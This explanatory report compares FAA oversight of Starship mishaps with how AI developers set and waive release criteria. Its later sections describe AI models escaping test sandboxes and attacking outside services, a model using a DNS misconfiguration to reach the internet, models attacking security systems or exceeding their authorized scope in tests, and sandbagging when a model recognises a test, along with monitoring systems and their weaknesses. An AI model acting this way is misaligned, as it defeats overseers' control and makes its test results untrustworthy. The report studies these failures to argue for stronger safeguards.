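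In June 2023, as with SN8, SpaceX asked for permission and went ahead without it, though the FAA might have approved the change and skipping one poll may have made no difference to the safety of that flight. Fortune (2024) reported that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, called the penalties "more lawfare" and threatened to sue. The total is tiny for a company that has spent more than $15 billion developing Starship. The FAA can also suspend or revoke a licence, which would hurt a launch company far more.

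### From mishap to accepted report

After something goes wrong, the FAA first asks whether it happened during licensed activity. A SpaceX vehicle that exploded during a launchpad test in April 2019 did not count, because nobody had yet assigned it to a flight. If the activity was licensed, any of nine results makes the event a mishap under eCFR's *Part 401—Organization and Definitions*:

1. A death or serious injury.
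2. A malfunction of a safety-critical system.
3. A failure of the company's safety organization, operations or procedures.
4. A high risk of killing or seriously injuring someone on board or a member of the public.
5. Substantial damage to property unconnected with the launch.
6. Unplanned substantial damage to property connected with it.
7. The unplanned permanent loss of the vehicle.
8. Hazardous debris outside the planned area.
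9. Failure to complete the launch or reentry as planned.

The FAA judges whether the risk in item 4 was high and whether the damage in items 5 and 6 was substantial. The last item is so broad that a flight can count as a mishap even if it endangered no one. NASA took 21 months to declare Starliner's loss of control a mishap under its own rules, while the FAA declared a mishap five days after Starship's twelfth flight.

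After a mishap, the company must notify the FAA immediately if anyone has died or been seriously injured, and within 24 hours otherwise. It then has five days to send a preliminary written report. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major US transport accidents, leads the investigation if someone dies or is seriously injured, or if debris damages outside property in a way that could have killed someone. In other cases, the FAA can investigate or let the company do so.

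A company investigating a mishap follows the mishap plan that the FAA approved with its licence. FAA staff can attend the company's meetings, see its records and review its test results, and they sometimes ask it to investigate further. After one mishap, a company traced the failure to hardware that it had not qualified for flight, and the FAA told it to find out what it should have done differently in qualifying the part.

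The company's final report must identify root causes and corrective actions. Before its next flight, the company must take measures to prevent a recurrence, unless the FAA agrees otherwise. Its licence remains active throughout, so this requirement, rather than a suspension, prevents it from flying.

### Two ways back to flight

Before a company returns to flight, the FAA usually accepts the final mishap report, which closes the investigation. The company then carries out the corrective actions and meets any other licence requirements.

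Since 2020, the FAA has also allowed companies to fly before the investigation closes, by making a return-to-flight determination. According to the FAA's *Compliance, Enforcement & Mishap*, the company must show that it has already identified and implemented measures to prevent a recurrence. It must also show one of two things:

- The mishap did not jeopardize public safety, and further flights would not pose an unacceptable risk.
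- The company has sufficiently reduced the public safety risks that the mishap created.

The FAA also considers where the vehicle and its debris went, how the company's safety organization and flight safety system performed, and whether the original risk calculations are still valid.

Letting a company fly again before its investigation ends makes sense when the failure clearly affects only the mission. The first company to use this route had lost thrust after a battery failed, and its rocket had not reached orbit. Keeping that rocket grounded might have helped its customers, but the FAA's job is to protect the public. The requirement to prevent a recurrence is hard to meet this early, because a company that is still investigating may have the wrong cause. The FAA can accept that risk if the public would be safe even if the fix failed.

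### Five Starship flights

Starship is a two-stage rocket. Its booster, Super Heavy, is supposed to return after a few minutes while its upper stage, the ship, flies on. The FAA has handled Starship's failures in different ways.

| Flight | What went wrong | FAA classification | Way back to flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, April 2023 | Launch pad and rocket both broke up | Mishap | FAA accepted the report after 140 days |
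| 7, January 2025 | Ship broke up during its climb | Mishap | Return-to-flight determination before the report was finished |
| 9, May 2025 | Booster and ship both lost | Mishap for the ship only | FAA accepted the report after 80 days |
| 12, May 2026 | Booster hit the sea at high speed | Mishap | FAA accepted the report after 52 days |

On Flight 1, the foundation of the launch pad failed and threw debris and sand into the air. The rocket then went off course, and its flight termination system issued a destruct command. The FAA (2023) wrote that the rocket broke up only "after an unexpected delay". That delay mattered most for the public, because a risk calculation that assumes prompt destruction will mispredict where the debris falls.

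SpaceX's report listed 63 corrective actions, including more testing of the termination system. After the FAA accepted the report, SpaceX still needed a licence modification before it could launch again, because the original licence covered only one flight. It also had to show that it had carried out the corrective actions directly tied to public safety, which were only part of the list.

Flight 7's ship vibrated several times more strongly than it had in tests, and the stress caused fuel leaks and then a fire. Flying's *As SpaceX Continues Starship Investigation, FAA Authorizes Return to Flight* reported that the FAA activated a debris response area, which keeps aircraft away from falling debris, and that airliners were diverted or held. SpaceX said any surviving debris would have fallen within areas it had identified beforehand. There were no injuries and only minor damage.

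Clearing Flight 8 did not necessarily mean that Flight 7 had been harmless, because the FAA's current conditions also allow a return to flight if the company has reduced the risks enough. Flying nevertheless concluded that the FAA must have agreed that Flight 7 had not jeopardized safety. The article also reported concern about a conflict of interest because of SpaceX's growing involvement in the FAA's activities. That concern is a reason for the FAA to publish its grounds for such a decision, but is not evidence that the decision was wrong.

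Flight 8's ship exploded on 6 March 2025. Revill's *FAA Concludes Blue Origin, Space X January 'Mishap' Investigations* reports that the FAA had verified that SpaceX would carry out eleven corrective actions from Flight 7 before that launch. The second explosion alone does not show that the FAA made a mistake, because the FAA had not promised that the ship would survive. The effect on other aircraft is a stronger objection. Astronomy's *FAA grounds SpaceX Starship after V3 debut* (2026) reports that the FAA diverted 28 aircraft, held 40 and delayed 171 departures. It also cites a report that an Iberian Airlines flight with 283 people aboard declared an emergency to cross the debris area and land.

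The numerical limits do not cover the danger to a plane that runs low on fuel while waiting for debris to clear. The limit for aircraft covers only the chance that debris hits one, and the casualty calculation for the public excludes people in aircraft. The FAA later enlarged the areas it closes for Starship flights, which makes surprises less likely but disrupts more air traffic. It estimates that new Starship routes will affect more than 13,000 commercial aircraft operations a year.

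The arrangement also depends on quick warnings. Steve Jangelis, who chairs aviation safety for the Air Line Pilots Association, said the FAA had activated a debris area within its deadline of six and a half minutes on only one of four Starship flights. He partly blamed slow responses from SpaceX.

### Failures approved in advance

The FAA handled part of Flight 9 through a different kind of exception. If a company tells the FAA beforehand that a test may damage its vehicle, and the FAA agrees, the damage does not count as a mishap. The exception does not apply if the test kills or seriously injures anyone, damages unrelated property, or sends hazardous debris outside the agreed area.

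Ex Terra's *FAA Requires Mishap Investigation for SpaceX Starship Flight 9* lists the FAA's exceptions for that flight. Those for the booster included failure of the grid fins that steer it, poor engine ignition during the landing burn, and a hard impact with the water. Those for the ship included engine failures during certain burns and failure of its heat shield or flaps during reentry. The FAA decided that an exception covered the loss of the booster but none covered the loss of the ship.

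These exceptions reclassify a failure, which is one of the riskier ways to get past a limit. But the FAA agreed to them before the flight and attached conditions that an outsider could check afterward, whereas Shuttle managers reclassified foam loss after it had happened. The exceptions also keep investigators from spending months on a failure that was an accepted risk of the test.

The booster's loss shows how hard it can be to match an event to the list. SpaceX flew it back at an unusually steep angle to find its limits. Dinner reports in *SpaceX completes investigation into recent Starship failures* (2025) that SpaceX believes the extra force ruptured a propellant line, and that the booster exploded about a kilometer above the sea with 12 of 13 landing engines lit. A ruptured line does not plainly fit any of the three booster failures on the list. The FAA had classified the loss before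 SpaceX published this explanation. SpaceX still investigated the booster, so engineers lost little information here, but a less thorough company might have stopped investigating.

Flight 12, on 22 May 2026, was the first flight of a larger version of Starship. The ship reached its splashdown site despite losing an engine, but the booster could not light all its engines for the return and hit the Gulf of Mexico hard. The FAA classified the booster's performance as a mishap, although it had approved an exception for a hard water impact on Flight 9. Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026) noted that the FAA did not say which part of the licence the booster had violated. Without that explanation, other companies cannot easily tell which test failures the FAA will accept and which it will classify as mishaps.

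The FAA closed the Flight 12 investigation on 13 July. The Spokesman-Review's *SpaceX clears Starship mishap probe before next test flight this week* reports that the ship's engines damaged the booster with heat during stage separation and pushed it into an unexpected position. The FAA also blamed "erroneous engine alarm system settings". SpaceX identified four corrective actions, compared with 63 after Flight 1. But Flight 12 had not destroyed a launch pad or revealed a slow termination system, so the totals are weak evidence of how thorough each investigation was. Flight 13 successfully completed a full-length test on 24 July, according to Aviation Week's *SpaceX Nails Test Objectives For Starship-Super Heavy Flight 13* (2026).

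### Companies that investigate themselves

GAO found that the FAA led the government's response to 49 of the 50 mishaps between 2000 and mid-January 2023, and let the company investigate in all 49. The NTSB led the investigation of the other mishap, a 2014 test flight accident that killed a crew member. FAA officials said they decided case by case whether to let the company investigate, but they had no written criteria for the decision.

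The FAA's main argument for letting companies lead their own investigations is that each company's rocket is nearly unique and its own engineers know it best. Officials estimated that investigations by the FAA itself would take 10 to 20 times longer. At that rate, the 52 days between Flight 12 and the end of its investigation would become 17 to 34 months. The estimate may be too high, since the FAA has an interest in defending its present method, but even an investigation five times as long would ground a rocket for most of a year.

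Launch companies also told GAO that they separate investigators from the staff who worked on the failed vehicle, and that customers and insurers punish careless work. That pressure is stronger when a customer loses a satellite than when a fault endangers the public without harming the payload.

NTSB officials pointed out that a company investigating itself has an interest in the result, and an insurer doubted that inexperienced companies would investigate rigorously. The 40 investigation reports that GAO reviewed are better evidence. Companies had completed these reports before 2021, when the FAA began requiring them to look for a root cause. Some reports gave only a technical cause, including one that attributed the mishap to a structural failure without explaining why the structure had failed.

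The FAA has also hired the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit research center, to review some investigations. These reviews found broader problems that the companies had left out, such as weaknesses in a company's basic development processes. NASA's two investigations of commercial failures also reached broader conclusions than the companies did. In one, the company blamed flawed material in a tank, while NASA pointed to the company's processes. FAA officials replied that they had asked Aerospace for broader observations, so the difference did not prove that the companies' work was too narrow. That is a reasonable explanation for the Aerospace findings, but it doesn't explain why NASA also found more.

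FAA officials also said they did not believe any company had failed to report a violation it found during an investigation. But they rely on the companies to report violations, so they would be unlikely to know if one had failed to do so.

Outsiders can rarely check any of this. The NTSB publishes its reports, but the FAA does not plan to publish Aerospace's reports because they may contain trade secrets and technical data that export law protects. In 2010 the FAA tried to set up a voluntary system for sharing lessons, but no company joined. Competitors are the most likely to repeat a company's mistake, and they can remain unaware of it.

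The best compromise is probably to let companies investigate and have independent engineers review the results. The FAA was moving that way by 2023, when officials said they had "largely defaulted" to asking for Aerospace's support on every mishap. Publishing even a short account of the cause and fixes, as the FAA did for Flight 1 and in part for Flight 12, would let competitors learn from a mishap without exposing the company's designs.

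### Rewriting Part 450

The FAA adopted Part 450 to replace several older sets of rules, and gave companies with older licences until 10 March 2026 to move to it. In August 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the transportation secretary to re-evaluate Part 450 and to amend or rescind parts of it where appropriate. In August 2026, the casualty limits, the nine-part definition of a mishap and the requirement to investigate root causes were still in force.

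Much of the argument for reform concerns delay. The law gives the FAA 180 days to decide on a new licence. In September 2025 the FAA said it had taken 93 days on average over the previous two years, and that incomplete applications and changes to a company's plans caused much of the delay. Both periods start when the FAA accepts an application, so they exclude the time a company spends preparing one the agency will accept. The FAA also said that the company, not the agency, sets the pace of a mishap investigation.

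The FAA has changed how it handles mishap investigations more than it has changed its limits. In September 2025 it sent GAO an evaluation of its mishap process, new return-to-flight procedures and software for tracking each case. GAO accepted this but kept its other recommendation open because the FAA still had not set criteria for when a company may investigate its own mishap.

The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* discusses charging launch companies fees to fund more oversight, and moving the FAA's space office to a higher level of the Department of Transportation. By 2023 the FAA had cut its inspection teams for lower-risk launches from seven people to three to keep up with the number of flights. Extra money could restore the larger teams and shorten licence reviews without loosening any safety limit.

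## How AI developers write, apply and change release criteria

The FAA limits the risk that commercial spaceflight companies may pose to the public, while AI developers mostly set their own limits. A release criterion is a condition that a developer sets in advance for training a model further, using it internally or releasing it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined the documents in which twelve companies had published such conditions after a 2024 summit in Seoul.

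Anthropic and OpenAI, which make Claude and ChatGPT, base their frameworks on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model could cause a catastrophe or help someone cause one. When a model reaches a threshold, the developer has to add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the model. The developer can release the model if it judges these safeguards good enough, whereas a rocket that violates a launch commit criterion cannot launch unless managers waive the criterion.

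### Few of the limits are numbers

The table gives some of the main thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, and in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Threshold | What the model can do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use them | Judgment |
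| Anthropic: novel weapons | Replace the scarce, world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need | Judgment |
| Anthropic: sabotage | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Judgment |
| Anthropic: automated research | Replace all its research staff at up to five times the cost, or help double the pace of AI progress | Partly numerical |
| OpenAI: cybersecurity, "Critical" | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Judgment |
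| OpenAI: self-improvement, "Critical" | Outperform human research scientists, or produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Partly numerical |

OpenAI's "High" level, which is below "Critical", covers models that significantly increase existing dangers. High models need safeguards against misuse before release, and Critical models also need safeguards during development.

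Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels". According to a post by the marketing firm Winsome Marketing, if a model has reached one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case before an external launch and must show that it has reduced the risks to a "manageable" level. Deciding what is manageable is also a judgment. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

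Even the numerical limits depend on estimates. Anthropic explains its doubling rule with an example in which computing power and better methods together normally bring a ninefold improvement in a year. Doubling that pace would mean two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold improvement. If Anthropic instead estimated the normal rate at 12-fold, the threshold would rise to 144-fold, and a year of 100-fold progress would cross the first threshold but not the second.

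Anthropic revised this rule in July 2026 to exclude cases in which AI speeds up research but overall progress does not accelerate. If progress without AI tools had slowed to threefold a year and AI brought it back to ninefold, AI would have doubled the pace, but the model would not cross the threshold. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue unchanged, while the rule is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement.

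OpenAI runs automated tests and chooses in advance which scores will count as warning signs. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, gives it the best available tools, and treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. A model that reaches a warning score has not necessarily crossed the capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, weighs all the evidence and can ask for more.

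In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, because tests chosen early could miss new dangers or be stricter than the real threshold warranted. Both are sound objections to an outdated limit, but a developer that chooses its tests later loses some of the protection that launch teams get from setting their limits before the countdown.

### Who makes the decision

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can accept or reject. A board committee oversees their decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide together whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission, must also approve if the argument for proceeding depends heavily on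 the risks that competitors already pose.

NASA's technical authorities have more power than OpenAI's advisory group, because a program normally needs their agreement to waive a requirement. Anthropic's officer has a say in the decision, but also proposes changes to the policy with the chief executive. The board must approve those changes, so the two people who apply the policy can't change it alone.

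Anthropic shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, which gives people outside the decision a chance to notice what a summary has left out. Staff can also report violations anonymously.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis. Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to doing the latter alone.

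Anthropic's main argument for changing its policy is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while others kept going, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic (2026) also said that it wanted to make its decisions more transparent, and the new policy requires a public risk report every three to six months.

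The newsletter Transformer headlined its article on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". The headline was too sweeping, because OpenAI voluntarily paused training later that year. However, a company that pauses at its own discretion has not made a commitment that outsiders can hold it to.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. First, it will delay if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon match it. That delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong safety argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will match their precautions. Neither promise applies if Anthropic is uncertain about its competitors, whereas under the lightning rules uncertainty about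 a cloud stops the launch. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

The argument about competitors is reasonable for any one company but can go badly wrong when they all use it. If five developers each impose a 1 percent chance of catastrophe per year, the total is about 4.9 percent, and it falls to about 3.9 percent if one pauses. Each company could truthfully say that its pause would leave most of the risk, and nobody would have decided whether 4.9 percent was acceptable. The Shuttle's critical items list had the same weakness. Anthropic partly addresses this problem by promising to state when its models pose a high absolute risk, even if its share of the total is small.

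OpenAI has a narrower clause. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only if it can confirm the release and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI did not cite this clause when it released its first Critical model in September 2026. The FAA has no equivalent clause that would raise a launch company's casualty limit if a competitor flew a more dangerous rocket.

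### Other ways past a threshold

The developers have used most of the routes that let a rocket program fly outside a limit.

| Decision | Route | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, 2026 | Rewrote the limit | One company's pause could leave the least careful developers in front |
| Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from a security standard, 2025 | Rewrote the limit | Few employees could steal a model, and theft was not the main danger at that level |
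| Anthropic turns its threshold for self-replicating models into a prompt for more testing, 2024 | Reclassified the capability | Models at that level did not need the stricter safeguards |
| OpenAI stops tracking persuasion, 2025 | Reclassified the risk | Persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm |
| OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Judged that the limit was met | Its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |

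OpenAI's decision on persuasion drew the clearest objections. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI's framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules instead, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (thezvi), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called OpenAI's argument "entirely unpersuasive". He agreed that society would have to respond, but did not think that excused OpenAI. He pointed out that the old Critical level had described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their nature.

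The new definition is a sensible way to choose priorities, but a model with that much power over people could still be harmful. OpenAI could have kept persuasion on its list of capabilities to research, as it did with nuclear weapons.

The table includes no ordinary waiver. Anthropic comes closest to having a procedure for one. It promises to track noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in a risk report and to report them, generally in a later report. Anthropic's public record of an exception can therefore appear months after the fact, whereas a NASA program needs approval for a waiver before it flies.

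### Three pauses and two versions of Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability broke out of their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the largest planned training runs remained on hold afterward.

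Astra, a model that had not taken part in the attack, was also approaching the Critical threshold for hacking. On 7 August, a day after reviewing the latest tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that threshold (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent that takes actions by itself.

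OpenAI applied the criterion well because it acted on its uncertainty instead of waiting for proof. NASA managers had waited for proof before the losses of Challenger and Columbia.

| What prompted the decision | What OpenAI stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, July | Some training for two weeks, and the largest run for longer | It restarted the largest run on 28 August under new security rules |
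| Possible Critical capability, 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet the new rules | It moved work to more secure systems and released Astra on 3 September |
| A model in training reached the internet, 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days | It resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet |
| GPT-6.1 Astra fell short in alignment tests, September | The planned October release | In November it cited the model as an example of one it had held back |

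The framework, though, is stricter than what OpenAI did. At the Critical level, it requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused some work and continued the rest under tighter controls. It could argue that those controls supplied the missing standard, since it wrote security requirements specifically for Astra. But it had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and on 18 August its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described that revision as work still to come. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient in the same announcement.

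The company's own staff therefore wrote the Critical requirements and judged whether Astra met them, all within a few weeks. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) had promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" meant in practice. A critique from the same year, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praised the general direction of the safeguards against misuse but had already found it very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

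Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI would at first give only a small group of testers the most advanced hacking features. OpenAI released the rest of the model widely, and its *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. Rocket managers rarely have this option, because they can't launch a rocket without its riskier parts.

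A developer can also withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. The same 2025 critic thought misuse of such models was relatively low-stakes, because people would probably notice small incidents before large ones and the developer could then act. This is a fair point about ordinary misuse, but it is less reassuring about a model that breaks out during training. Developers might also fail to act on small incidents, as Shuttle managers did when they learned to live with years of small warnings from the O-rings and foam.

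The September incident began when a research model used a configuration error in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to get past the network barriers and contact an outside chatbot. It happened about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run under the new rules, which suggests that the July fixes left a gap. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the halt lasted 11 days.

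OpenAI has since described a system called Control Room that resembles the automatic stops in a countdown. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the software running a model must get permission from Control Room before the model produces output. Another model monitors the one in training and can order a stop, which takes effect within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, the software blocks all requests until Control Room recovers. An agent could still do a lot in 35 seconds, and OpenAI said it was working to reduce the delay to zero.

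OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of a developer enforcing a release criterion. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. No accident had forced the decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says that a model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before external release.

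### Why a test score is not a pressure gauge

An engineer can check a pressure gauge against a known pressure and compare its reading with other instruments, as NASA did after STS-51-F. AI developers have no comparable standard for how dangerous a model is, and their tests can quickly become useless.

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score doesn't show how much more the model could do. OpenAI also worried about contamination, meaning that the model may have seen the answers in its training data. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the replacement test the company built from 20 recently disclosed flaws.

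In a sample of only twenty, a model that can exploit half of all such flaws would by chance score at least 65 percent or at most 35 percent about a quarter of the time. OpenAI also relied on a test in which experts set Astra to work on a hardened browser and operating system. Astra found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. This was much better evidence because it directly tested what the threshold describes, as the test behind the Artemis hydrogen limit did.

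The safeguards are harder to measure. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick its models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, and the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who made ten would succeed at least once about 59 percent of the time. Separate filters and account monitoring should catch some of those attempts, so the overall protection is probably better than that. But the higher refusal rate does not show whether the remaining risk is small enough.

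A model, unlike a valve, may recognize a test, which makes its behavior harder to test. OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the Hugging Face attack and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. Sol's result shows that the test could provoke such attempts, which makes Astra's result more informative.

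A dangerous model can still pass. Good behavior under one kind of temptation is weak evidence of good behavior under others, and a model may also behave better when it recognizes a test. Suppose a model recognizes nine tests out of ten and behaves well in those, but misbehaves 10 percent of the time when it does not suspect a test. It would misbehave in only 1 percent of tests, and there would be about a 37 percent chance of seeing no misbehavior in 100 tests. OpenAI's framework lists this problem, called sandbagging when a model deliberately underperforms, as an area for research, and Anthropic wants its outside reviewers to know how models can mislead their evaluators.

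The tools used to assess AI models may also come to depend on those models. Anthropic warns that advanced AI systems might do much of the research behind a risk assessment, so reviewers would have to consider whether those systems had manipulated the evidence. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon.

### The comparison with aviation

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because each generation of model develops new abilities unpredictably, which makes it hard to be as rigorous as aviation or nuclear power.

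*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* grades the twelve companies' documents on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyze and reduce risks, and how they govern those decisions. The scores can reveal missing commitments, but not whether a company would keep its commitments under pressure. NASA launched Challenger despite having written procedures far more detailed than these frameworks.

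OpenAI's point that models can have unpredictable abilities is a strong reason to expect AI developers to have weaker evidence than a flight readiness review gets. A Shuttle review could start from an accepted baseline and examine what had changed, whereas a much more capable model is closer to a first flight. But documentation is also more important for such a model, because the developer can't rely on the record of earlier ones.

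### Outside checks

Governments have begun to build on the companies' frameworks. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act applies to large developers, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models since August 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the California law and the EU's code of practice, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. These laws can make a company disclose and follow its own criteria, but they are a weaker check than the FAA's because the company still chooses most of the limits.

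In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence and agreed to independent assessments of their safety controls. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and cited the accord as one reason. These assessors will see unreleased models, training data and monitoring records. Outsiders usually learn much less about a launch company's mishap investigation. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported the agreements in the same week that California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

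In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of the September promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask the team to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable.

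Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, unlike the officials at Challenger's final readiness review.

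## Keeping exceptions from eroding AI release criteria

NASA's managers waived the O-ring constraint six times, completing the required paperwork each time. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI developers could drift in the same way while completing every evaluation and review they have promised. They trace similar patterns before the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979 and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019.

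An AI developer can't simply ban exceptions to its release criteria, because some limits turn out to be wrong. The spaceflight record suggests seven safeguards that make an exception harder to grant carelessly and harder to forget. An invented example shows what each would require.

A company has built a model that finds and repairs security flaws in its customers' software. Under its release criterion, the model may act outside its authorized scope (the systems and data the customer handed over) in at most 1 percent of test runs. In 1,000 runs it does so 30 times, or 3 percent. The true rate is probably between about 2 and 4.3 percent, so bad luck can't explain the result. Retraining would take six weeks, and the team asks for a waiver so that 40 customers can start now.

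OpenAI faced a similar problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it held back in September. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

### A published reason for each limit

Nobody can judge a request to exceed a limit without knowing why the limit was set where it is. The rationale for the lightning rules is public, and a panel revises the rules between launches. By contrast, NASA managers reconsidered the requirement for four working fuel sensors only when a sensor failed and a launch depended on their decision, even though technicians had already fixed the weakness that prompted the requirement.

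The invented company publishes the reason for its 1 percent limit. Its staff can investigate about 100 overreaches a month, and it expects customers to run 10,000 tasks a month. At the measured rate of 3 percent, there would be 300 overreaches, and staff would be unable to investigate two-thirds of them. An exception might be tolerable for a pilot of 2,000 tasks a month, which would produce about 60 overreaches at the measured rate and 86 at the top of the likely range, both within what staff can investigate.

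The company must not raise the limit to 3 percent while the request is pending. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how OpenAI meets California and EU rules, commits it to publishing material changes to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days. This gives outsiders a record, but a developer could still loosen a limit, release a model and explain the change four weeks later. A rule that applies stricter limits immediately, but looser ones only to models whose tests have not begun, would prevent this.

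OpenAI began rewriting its main framework after Astra had neared a critical threshold, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Even a sound revision looks suspect at that point, because its writers know which model it will affect.

### Automatic stops and logged overrides

During the Artemis II rehearsal, a computer ended the countdown when the hydrogen leak worsened, although the team had been managing the leak for some time. Before Challenger's last launch, an ice crew measured about 8°F on one booster, but the countdown continued because no criterion covered the reading.

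In the hypothetical company, the release software blocks the model's release if the test result exceeds 1 percent. A manager can override the block, but the software records the manager's name and reason and sends both to whoever has the authority to grant waivers.

OpenAI has proposed something similar for training. Under the guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, an alert would reach a person on call and automatically pause the affected run. Developers would store records of what their AI agents did where nobody can alter them.

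The company still needs the override because a stop can be mistaken, as on STS-51-F, where a sensor was faulty. False alarms also become a larger share of all alarms as a model improves and overreaches less often. A monitor might catch 95 percent of overreaches and wrongly flag 1 percent of ordinary tasks. If 60 of 2,000 tasks were overreaches, it would raise about 57 true alarms and 19 false ones. If two were, it would raise about two true alarms and 20 false ones. When about nine in ten alarms are false, staff will be tempted to stop checking them, so someone has to review the log as well as keep it.

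Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. Constantin put the overhead of OpenAI's new system at about 20 percent, which gives any team under a deadline a reason to ask for an exemption.

### Waivers that expire and add up

If the company grants this request, the next team may ask for a limit only 10 percent looser than the last one, and so may the team after that. Ten such waivers in a row multiply the limit by

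1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6,

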